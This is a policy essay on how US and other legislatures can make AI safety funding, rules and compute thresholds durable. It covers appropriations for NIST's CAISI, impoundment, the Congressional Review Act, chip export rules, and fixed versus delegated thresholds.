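In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Indian Health Service could close a programme that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest and redirect the money, and that courts could not review its choice. Committee reports had repeatedly mentioned the programme, but Congress had appropriated a lump sum for the whole agency.

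Agencies usually follow committee reports anyway, because the same committees write their next budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* tells those departments to submit a spending plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law, and to justify any money they move. Such instructions work well when an agency's leaders want to keep the committee's goodwill, but less well if the White House has told them to close a programme.

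H.R. 8845 contains a stronger alternative. Its text reserves $274.6 million for the local projects listed in a table in the committee report and forbids NIST to transfer that money to anything else. If the bill became law, the table would bind NIST. Congress could protect CAISI's funding with a similar sentence.

"Up to $15 million" is a ceiling, so NIST could give CAISI much less and still comply. The fiscal 2026 explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI. To guarantee the centre's budget, Congress would have to put a minimum in the law itself.

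### When a president declines to spend

A president can also withhold money that Congress has appropriated, which is called impoundment. President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act lets a president delay spending within a fiscal year, which it calls a deferral, but only for limited reasons such as preparing for contingencies or saving money through efficiency, and not because the president disagrees with the programme.

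To cancel spending altogether, the president must ask Congress for a rescission. The administration can hold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, and must then release it unless Congress has passed a law cancelling it. Such a law needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so fifty-one senators can cancel funding that took sixty votes to pass.

In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $9 billion in funding at Trump's request. Around $1.1 billion of it was for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported public radio and television stations. Congress had long funded the Corporation two years in advance to shield it from political pressure, but the new law cancelled both years' money at once. In January 2026, the Corporation's board voted to dissolve it.

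In a pocket rescission, the president avoids the need for a vote by sending the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over. On 28 August 2025, Trump used this method on $4.9 billion of foreign aid. GAO considers it illegal, since it lets the president cancel spending without Congress's agreement. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but the Supreme Court suspended the order for about $4 billion of it on 26 September, four days before the money expired. In a brief, preliminary opinion, the Court accepted that the 1974 Act probably barred the aid organizations from suing in the way they had.

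If that reasoning holds, recipients will often have to rely on GAO, whose head can sue under the Act to have money released. GAO found several violations in 2025, including at the National Institutes of Health, but did not sue. Plaintiffs have sometimes done better under other laws. In February 2026, for example, a federal judge ordered the administration to restore funding for a rail tunnel under the Hudson River after New York and New Jersey sued.

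Under H.R. 8845, NIST's research money would "remain available until expended", so a pocket rescission could not make it expire. But an administration could still defund CAISI by spending the whole $1 billion on other NIST research. The Impoundment Control Act would not apply, because the administration would not have withheld any money.

Congress also protects programmes from presidents who want to cut them. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Trump asked for a 57 percent cut to NSF in fiscal 2026, but appropriators agreed on $8.8 billion, slightly below the previous $9.1 billion. For fiscal 2027, he requested no money for a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers, and the House committee kept its full $175 million.

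### Money from outside the yearly vote

The US Patent and Trademark Office covers its costs from fees, but it still needs Congress's permission to spend them. H.R. 8845 appropriates $5.16 billion for the office and reduces that sum as fees arrive, so the expected cost to taxpayers is zero. If the office collects more than $5.16 billion, the surplus goes into a reserve, and the office must submit a spending plan to the appropriations committees before using it. An AI testing body funded by fees would still depend on the yearly appropriations bill. It would also depend on a handful of large developers, which might expect a say in how it tested their models.

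Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect borrowers and bank customers. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of from annual appropriations. Each quarter, its director requests the amount "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must pay it, up to a legal limit. The limit was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Lenders challenged the arrangement, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in May 2024.

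The design protected the bureau from a Congress that might refuse to fund it, but it left funding requests to a director the president could dismiss. In February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the bureau's acting director. He requested nothing for the next quarter, arguing that the bureau's reserves were large enough, and ordered staff to stop most work. In April the administration tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, but a court blocked the dismissals. An appeals court panel sided with the administration in August. In December the full court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case.

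Congress also weakened the design in July 2025, when it lowered the limit from 12 to 6.5 percent through a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could pay the bureau only from profits, and that the Fed had none because its interest costs exceeded its income. A district judge rejected this argument on 30 December, and Vought requested $145 million the following month.

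An AI safety body could avoid part of this problem if its statute set a minimum payment and required the Federal Reserve, or another source, to make it without a request. A hostile director could still leave the money unspent, but it would remain available to the next director.

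## Agency rules and the Congressional Review Act

An AI body with a secure budget can test models and publish advice, but it needs legal powers to make a developer report anything. Congress usually authorizes an agency to decide by rule who must report, what and when, rather than spelling out these duties in full itself. How long a rule lasts can depend on the month in which the agency finishes it.

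### Making and repealing a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual method, called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agency identifies its legal authority, gathers evidence and estimates costs | Months to years |
| First White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks significant proposals and shows them to other agencies | Up to 90 days, sometimes longer |
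| Proposal and comment | The agency publishes the text, and anyone may respond | 30 to 60 days |
| Revision | The agency answers the significant comments and changes the text | Several months to over a year |
| Second White House review | The same office checks the final version | Up to 90 days, sometimes longer |
| Final rule | The agency publishes the rule with its reasons | Takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is a "major" rule |

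GAO examined sixteen rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years to complete on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen.

An agency must normally repeal a final rule through the same stages it used to issue it, because the Administrative Procedure Act counts repeal as rulemaking. Courts can also reject the agency's reasons. In 1981, the Transportation Department dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. In 2009, the Court added that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must admit that it is changing course and give good reasons. The agency must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old rule.

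These requirements have stopped many repeals. Agencies in Trump's first term lost or abandoned most of the lawsuits over their policy changes, according to a count by New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful, under a "good cause" exception that courts have usually read narrowly.

### Proposals, interim rules and guidance

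A proposed rule has none of this protection. It binds nobody, and a new administration can withdraw it with a short notice or leave it unfinished.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on reporting by AI developers, but it never finished it. The rule would have covered any company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or owned a very large computing cluster. Each company would have reported every quarter on its plans, security measures and safety test results. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than fifteen companies. Comments closed on 11 October, leaving the department about three months to finish the rule before Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the rule.

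An interim rule binds companies at once, but it can be as easy to remove as to issue. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from notice and comment and from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, suspended for a year an interim rule that had extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. It had issued the rule about six weeks earlier.

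An agency issues guidance to tell companies how it interprets the law or what it recommends. It can generally replace or withdraw that guidance without any formal procedure, as the White House budget office did with Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI.

### How Congress cancels a rule

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) lets Congress remove a final rule more quickly than a second rulemaking or an ordinary statute would. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office before the rule can take effect. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* notes that this includes interim rules. Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure for a joint resolution of disapproval. Only days when Congress is in session count, so the window usually lasts months.

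The procedure matters most in the Senate, where 30 senators can force a resolution out of committee after 20 days, floor debate cannot exceed ten hours, and a simple majority can pass the resolution. If it becomes law, with the president's signature or over a veto, the rule is void. The agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a later statute authorizes it.

Congress gets a second chance to overturn rules that agencies submit late in a session. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, explains that if fewer than 60 days remain in the session when an agency submits a rule, the review period restarts on the 15th day of the new Congress. Nobody knows the exact cut-off in advance, because it depends on when Congress adjourns. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the 2024 cut-off fell around 1 August.

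| Period | Rules cancelled | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2016 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017 and 2018 | 16 | Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump |

Hart-Curran dates all sixteen cancellations in the second row to 2017, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* spreads them over the two-year Congress, with the last in May 2018. The bill tracker ourcongress.app lists at least one more in 2026.

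Each wave followed a change of party in the White House. The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, points out that presidents are very unlikely to sign a resolution cancelling a rule that their own administration issued. Biden vetoed eleven disapproval resolutions, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. Exceptions are possible when the president does not control the agency. In November 2017, Trump signed a resolution cancelling a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued under an Obama-appointed director.

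The Democratic majorities of 2027 could therefore pass a resolution against one of Trump's AI rules without sixty votes in the Senate. But they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### The same rule in April and in November

Suppose the Commerce Department revives the reporting rule for AI developers and finishes it in 2028, and a president and Congress hostile to the rule take office in January 2029.

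| | Finished on 14 April 2028 | Finished on 15 November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock during 2028 | Probably runs out before Congress adjourns | Still running when Congress adjourns |
| Early 2029 | The fast procedure is no longer available | The clock restarts, and Congress has a fresh 60 days |
| Easiest way to repeal it | A second rulemaking, probably lasting a year or more, then lawsuits | A resolution passed by simple majorities and signed by the president, possibly by spring |
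| Reasons required | Yes, and a court can reject them | None |
| Position of a later, friendlier administration | Free to issue the rule again | Barred from issuing one that is substantially the same |

Delaying the rule from April to November would remove most of its protection, even though its text and legal authority would be the same. The president could decline to enforce either version in the meantime, but the April rule would still be law when the next president took office.

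An agency that needs two years for a rulemaking would have to begin by spring 2026 to meet the April date. Agencies know about this constraint, and Hart-Curran cites an account of how Biden's officials finished important rules early so that the next Congress could not use the Congressional Review Act to overturn them.

### The repeal of broadband privacy rules

In October 2016, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks, voted three to two to adopt privacy rules for broadband providers. The rules would have required providers to get a customer's consent before using or selling sensitive information, including browsing history and location. They also covered data security and breach reporting. Providers complained that companies such as Google and Facebook, which also profit from browsing data, faced no equivalent rule.

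The FCC had finished the rules late enough for the next Congress to cancel them. The Senate voted to cancel them on 23 March 2017 by 50 to 48, the House followed on 28 March by 215 to 205, and Trump signed the resolution on 3 April. No Democrat in either chamber voted for it, so an ordinary bill with the same effect would have fallen well short of sixty votes in the Senate. The main consent requirements had not yet taken effect, so providers could carry on as before.

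The FCC has never reinstated those requirements. In December 2017, it also dropped the legal classification of broadband that they were based on. That change put providers back under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive conduct case by case but had no similar consent rule.

After the cancellation, legislators in many states introduced replacement bills, most of which failed. Maine passed one in 2019 that gives its residents roughly the protection the federal rule would have given the whole country. It requires consent before a provider uses or sells a customer's browsing history. Industry groups sued, then dropped the case in 2022.

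### What "substantially the same" covers

The CRA does not define the phrase, and for two decades no court did. Agencies tested its meaning cautiously. By early 2021 they had reissued two cancelled rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*. One was a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. The new version gave states more flexibility over when to test, and Congress let it stand.

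The first court ruling came from the broadband case. In December 2023, the FCC adopted a new rule on how telecommunications companies must report data breaches, a subject that one part of the cancelled package had covered. Industry groups sued, and in August 2025 a panel of the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the rule two to one.

Hart-Curran describes how the judges disagreed over what to compare. The majority compared the whole new rule with the whole old one and found them different, because breach reporting had been only a small part of the 2016 package. It also found differences between the two sets of breach requirements. For example, the new rule covered relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments and gave companies more choice about how to notify customers. The dissenting judge compared only the two breach sections and thought the changes trivial. In his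 view, Congress had disapproved every part of the package, and the majority had shown agencies how to evade the CRA with small edits.

The Sixth Circuit vacated the panel's decision on 31 July so that the full court could rehear the case (*Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026). Neenan's *Telecom Industry Groups to Sixth Circuit* (2026) reports the industry groups' argument that if the breach rule stands, Congress will find it harder to get rid of a rule permanently. Neenan's later article, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (2026), reports that the judges asked both sides tough questions at the October rehearing.

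The bar can also conflict with the statute that requires a rule. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to collect a charge on methane emissions. In 2025, Congress cancelled the EPA's rule for doing so but left the requirement in place, and later postponed the charge until 2034. The EPA will then have to write a rule that meets the same requirement without being too similar to the cancelled rule. An AI agency could face the same problem if Congress ordered it to collect safety reports and a later Congress cancelled its rule.

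### Which agency actions count as rules

Until 2025, Congress relied on GAO to decide whether a document that an agency had not submitted was a "rule" under the CRA. If GAO says it is, its opinion stands in for submission and starts the 60-day clock. In 2025, Congress used this route on four federal land management plans, which the Interior Department had never treated as rules. Congress could also use it on decisions made years earlier, and The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) lists an Alaskan oil reserve decision from April 2022.

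Congress then overrode GAO. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal ones if the EPA grants it a waiver. GAO concluded that three such waivers were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed. On 21 May 2025, senators decided by majority vote that the waivers were rules, and they voted the next day for resolutions to cancel them. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, according to Ballotpedia (2025). California and other states sued.

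A year later, the EPA relabelled four older waivers, one of them from 2009, as rules and sent them to Congress. On 2 September 2026, a federal judge ordered the EPA to restore the waivers' previous status, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026). The order binds the EPA but leaves open whether a court can undo a cancellation that Congress has completed. The CRA bars courts from reviewing most decisions made under it, although two appeals courts have accepted that they can hear constitutional challenges. Congress has kept using the procedure. Newsroom America reported that the Senate had scheduled a resolution against another California standard, on pollution from ships in port, for 2 December.

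These precedents could allow Congress to cancel AI guidance that looks safe because it is several years old. GAO has held that the CRA covers nonbinding documents too. A future Congress might therefore ask GAO whether guidance that NIST never submitted was a rule, and cancel it if GAO said yes or if a Senate majority no longer deferred to GAO. NIST might then be unable to issue similar guidance to replace it.

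### Export rules on AI chips

The most important federal AI rules so far have been export controls, which gain little from the protections of ordinary rulemaking. The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The interim rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and low-risk destinations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). It also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) says this applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

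Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An interim rule formally rescinded it eighteen months later, in November 2026. Congress could have cancelled the rule under the CRA in early 2025 but had no need to, since the administration could decline to enforce it.

The November rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.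 The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule's scheduled effective date.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also backed a bill to give it that authority, which suggests it thought the existing statute might not be enough. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but the export law limits court review, which would make a challenge difficult.

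The CRA poses little threat to the November rule. Commerce issued it so late in the session that the 2027 Congress should get a new 60-day period to review it, but Trump would have to sign any cancellation. By January 2029 that period will have ended. A new president could still replace the rule without notice and comment. This administration has already changed its chip policy once, in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licences for sales to China. A statute would be harder to reverse. Lau and colleagues report that a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

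### Whether a late rule is worse than none

Some critics of the CRA argue that an agency should not finish a rule in the last months of a presidency, because if Congress cancels the rule, the agency cannot issue a similar one later. If the agency leaves the proposal unfinished, the next friendly administration can complete it. The Commerce reporting proposal is an example. The department published it about six weeks after the estimated cut-off of 1 August 2024, so the Congress of 2025 could have cancelled any final version. Because Commerce never finished the rule, the CRA does not prevent a future administration from issuing almost the same text if the Defense Production Act still gives it the authority.

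Most rules finished late in a president's term survive. Agencies publish roughly 3,000 final rules a year, so more than a thousand probably fell within the carry-over period of 2024, and Congress cancelled at most 22. A controversial AI rule would face a much higher risk than that average. Even so, Congress has limited floor time, and the party opposed to the rule must win the presidency and both chambers. Agencies that finish a rule after the November election know who has won, and the risk is small if the government will remain divided.

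The effect of a cancellation also depends on how courts read the bar on reissuing a cancelled rule. Under the Sixth Circuit panel's reading, an agency whose broad package is cancelled can reissue its parts as narrower rules. A short, simple rule benefits much less from that reading. For example, a duty on about fifteen companies to report large training runs and test results has few features to vary, so a second version would closely resemble the first. Under the dissenting judge's reading, a broad package is riskier than a short rule, because its cancellation would block every part.

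The AI Diffusion rule suggests that the Act's bar on reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form can inconvenience the party that cancelled it. The November 2026 rule is narrower, but it again requires licences for chips going to data centres around the world. A Legal 500 article stresses the resemblance in its title, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). If Republicans in Congress had cancelled the earlier rule in 2025, opponents could now claim that Trump's rule was substantially the same. The claim would probably fail, but a cautious Commerce Department might have written a weaker rule to avoid it.

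An agency that has missed the summer cut-off should therefore finish a rule if a party that supports it will keep Congress or the presidency, or if companies will make changes they are unlikely to reverse before the rule is repealed. If a party that opposes the rule has just won both Congress and the presidency, and the rule is short and has not yet changed what companies do, the agency would do better to publish its evidence and leave the rule as a proposal.

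## Technical numbers in law: fixed by the legislature or left to an agency

The Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule used a compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model. If a legislature writes the threshold into a statute, officials cannot change it, whether they dislike the law or see that the number is out of date. If an agency sets the threshold, a friendly administration can keep it current, but a hostile one can raise it until it covers nobody, for example by changing 10^26 to 10^30 in one line of a regulation.

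### Four thresholds and who can change them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. Compute is popular because developers can estimate it before training starts, so duties can begin early. Four well-known provisions have used it:

| Provision | Number | Who may change it | Changed by late 2026? |
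|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials, or the president by a new order | No, but Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, by a new statute | Apparently not |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, combined at first with a test of computing costs | The legislature, by a new statute | Yes, a revenue test replaced the cost test in March 2026 |
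| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | No |

Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for models, until the Commerce Secretary defined which models and computing clusters developers had to report. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* shows that Commerce's proposal of September 2024 kept that threshold but raised the minimum networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce thus proposed to narrow one of the order's tests within a year, without a new statute or executive order.

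California's legislature kept control of the technical definitions in SB 53. The law's computing threshold includes computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only legislators can act on its advice. Amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

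New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used computing costs to define which developers it covered, but legislative leaders had already agreed to replace that test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March replaced it with annual revenue above $500 million. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The 10^26 figure appears to remain in the definition of a frontier model, as in California. Changing a statutory number requires amending the statute, which may take only three months when the governor and legislative leaders agree.

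The amended Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power probably does not extend to the threshold, since an agency normally cannot override a definition the legislature wrote.

The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that a law empowers it to adopt. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act in July, did not change the figure and restated the procedure. Either Parliament or the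 Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

The Commission has not used this power, despite pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act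 secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models would soon pass 10^25. In November, the Commission's copy of the Act still showed the old figure.

The test that only a legislature could change lasted three months, while the one that officials could change has lasted more than two years. Officials who have the power to update a number may not use it, because raising or lowering the number provokes opposition and leaving it alone is easier to defend.

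### Two ways a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *r* years. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and the law applies above 10^26. The table shows how long it will be before developers can build that capability at the threshold, and soon afterwards below it.

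| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^27 to 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold. One of its sources, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, used language models' performance at predicting text between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or close to 3-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was five to fourteen months, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. A legislature that fixed a number today could not predict to within a year or two when it would stop working.

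The other problem comes from growth in the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, frontier models would use 16 to 25 times as much training compute as a threshold set at the frontier two years earlier. The law then covers many developers its drafters did not have in mind, and an agency with a fixed staff has to spread its attention among them. This growth depends on investment and the supply of chips, so it may not continue at the same rate.

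More efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, and larger training runs are a reason to raise it. Which matters more depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should not rise just because the largest models are growing, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. If they are worried about the unknown risks of the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as those models grow. A statute that delegates the number without stating its purpose lets an agency hostile to the law raise the threshold and describe the change as an update.

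Some weaknesses would remain even if the number were always current. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing regime attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses while it answers. Letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without adding to its training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which takes much less compute. California counts fine-tuning, but this helps little with such models because fine-tuning typically adds less than 1 percent to the original training compute. The same paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

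*Beyond Training* nevertheless defends compute thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve closer attention. That seems right, but it means an agency needs authority to change the metric as well as the number. The EU Act partly provides this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

### The 180-day rule and the 90 percent cut

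The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 sets out when American police can read stored email. For messages up to 180 days old, they need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. For older messages, they need only a subpoena or a less demanding court order. The distinction made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so legislators could regard a message left on a company's computer for six months as abandoned.

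Free webmail with ample storage removed that reason in the 2000s, because people began keeping years of email on companies' servers. Nobody had amended the rule, but it now exposed far more private material. This is drift, in which a rule's effect changes because nobody updates it as circumstances change. No agency had the power to adjust the figure, and Congress never managed to. In 2016, the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require warrants regardless of a message's age, but the Senate did not pass it.

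A court supplied most of the remedy instead. In 2010, the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. Large providers then began demanding warrants nationwide, and the Justice Department largely accepted this, though the 180-day rule is still in the statute. Courts are unlikely to fix an outdated compute threshold in the same way, because no constitutional right requires a developer to report its safety tests.

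Congress set fixed emissions targets for cars in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 standards allowed, and nitrogen oxides had to fall 90 percent by the following year. Carmakers said they had no technology that could do this. The EPA could postpone each deadline by one year if it made certain findings, but it could not lower the target.

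In 1973, after a court told it to reconsider an earlier refusal, the EPA granted the extra year, but its interim standards were strict enough that manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most 1975 models. The industry had to go back to Congress for longer delays, which it obtained in 1974 and 1977. New cars met the hydrocarbon target in about 1980 and the carbon monoxide target a year later. Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides, and carmakers reached the original level only in the 1990s. Carmakers met all three original targets late, but the targets forced them to develop and install equipment that a more flexible standard might not have required.

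The 90 percent target measured the pollution itself, so it meant the same thing in 1980 as in 1970. The age of an email was only a proxy for whether its owner still cared about it, and failed as a proxy when people's habits changed. Training compute is also a proxy, in this case for capability, and engineers are working to weaken the connection between the two. On this comparison, a compute threshold is like the 180-day rule and needs a way to be revised.

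### Delegation after Loper Bright

The Supreme Court has changed how much room agencies have when Congress leaves a number out of a statute. From 1984, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, especially if its reading is old and consistent, but they do not have to defer to it.

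Under the Court's ruling, Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by expressly authorizing it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable." A judge then checks that the agency stayed within that authority and reasoned properly.

Suppose a statute requires "developers of advanced AI models" to report safety tests, and the Commerce Department decides that "advanced" means more than 10^26 FLOP. Before 2024, a court would probably have upheld any reasonable figure. Now a developer can argue that the department has misread the word, and the judge must determine its best meaning with little help from the text. If the statute instead covers models "above a level of training compute that the Secretary shall set by rule," the developer has to show that the Secretary's choice was unreasonable, which is much harder.

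Two other doctrines favour clear wording. The Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance, as it held in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Congress must also give the agency a principle to follow. A delegation that stated the threshold's purpose would help satisfy both doctrines and make it harder for a later secretary to justify a number that covered nobody.

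*Loper Bright* can also make a policy more durable. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could reinterpret an unclear statute and expect courts to defer to it again. Now, once a court has settled what a statute means, that reading generally binds later administrations unless Congress amends the text. Express delegation is less stable, because each secretary can use the same discretion differently. *Loper Bright* applies to federal statutes, so it does not determine how state courts will read the California and New York laws.

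### Designs between a fixed number and full discretion

A statute can set a default that an agency may only tighten. Congress has done this for household appliances, where the Energy Department may raise an efficiency standard but not weaken it. In January 2001, just before Clinton left office, the department required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. The Bush administration lowered the requirement to 20 percent. In 2004, a federal appeals court held that the statute forbade the change, and the stricter standard took effect in 2006.

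An AI statute could cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "or any lower amount that the Secretary sets by rule." A hostile secretary could not raise the threshold above 10^26, and the statute could also prohibit reversing earlier reductions. If Congress cancelled a reduction under the Congressional Review Act, the 10^26 threshold would still apply. The weakness is that the law would cover more and more developers as training runs grew. Congress could allow exemptions for models that passed certain tests, but a hostile agency might grant them too freely.

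Under the EU's procedure, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and either legislative body can veto the change. Congress cannot adopt this procedure in the same form, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down provisions that let one chamber overturn an executive decision. Congress could therefore stop an agency's new threshold only by passing a law, with the president's signature or a veto override.

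Indexing adjusts a threshold by formula, so no official has to act. A statute could divide its threshold by three each year, so that 10^26 became about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If progress turned out to be 6-fold a year, a threshold that began at the right level would be four times too high after two years, compared with 36 times if it had stayed fixed. A law aimed at the frontier could instead set its threshold as a fraction of the largest training run that developers had reported, provided that they reported accurately.

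A scheduled review is more effective if missing it has consequences. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and environmental groups have won court orders forcing it to finish. California's yearly recommendations impose no comparable duty on legislators, and the EU's phrase "when necessary" sets no deadline. A statute could combine review with indexing, so that a formula adjusts the number whenever an agency misses its deadline.

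A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. With inflation at 3 percent a year, California's and New York's $500 million test would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years. Accountants can also verify revenue easily. But revenue has little to do with danger, and a new company could train a very capable model before it had many customers. California deals with this partly by combining the revenue and compute tests. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, frontier developers below $500 million still have to publish a less demanding transparency report. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

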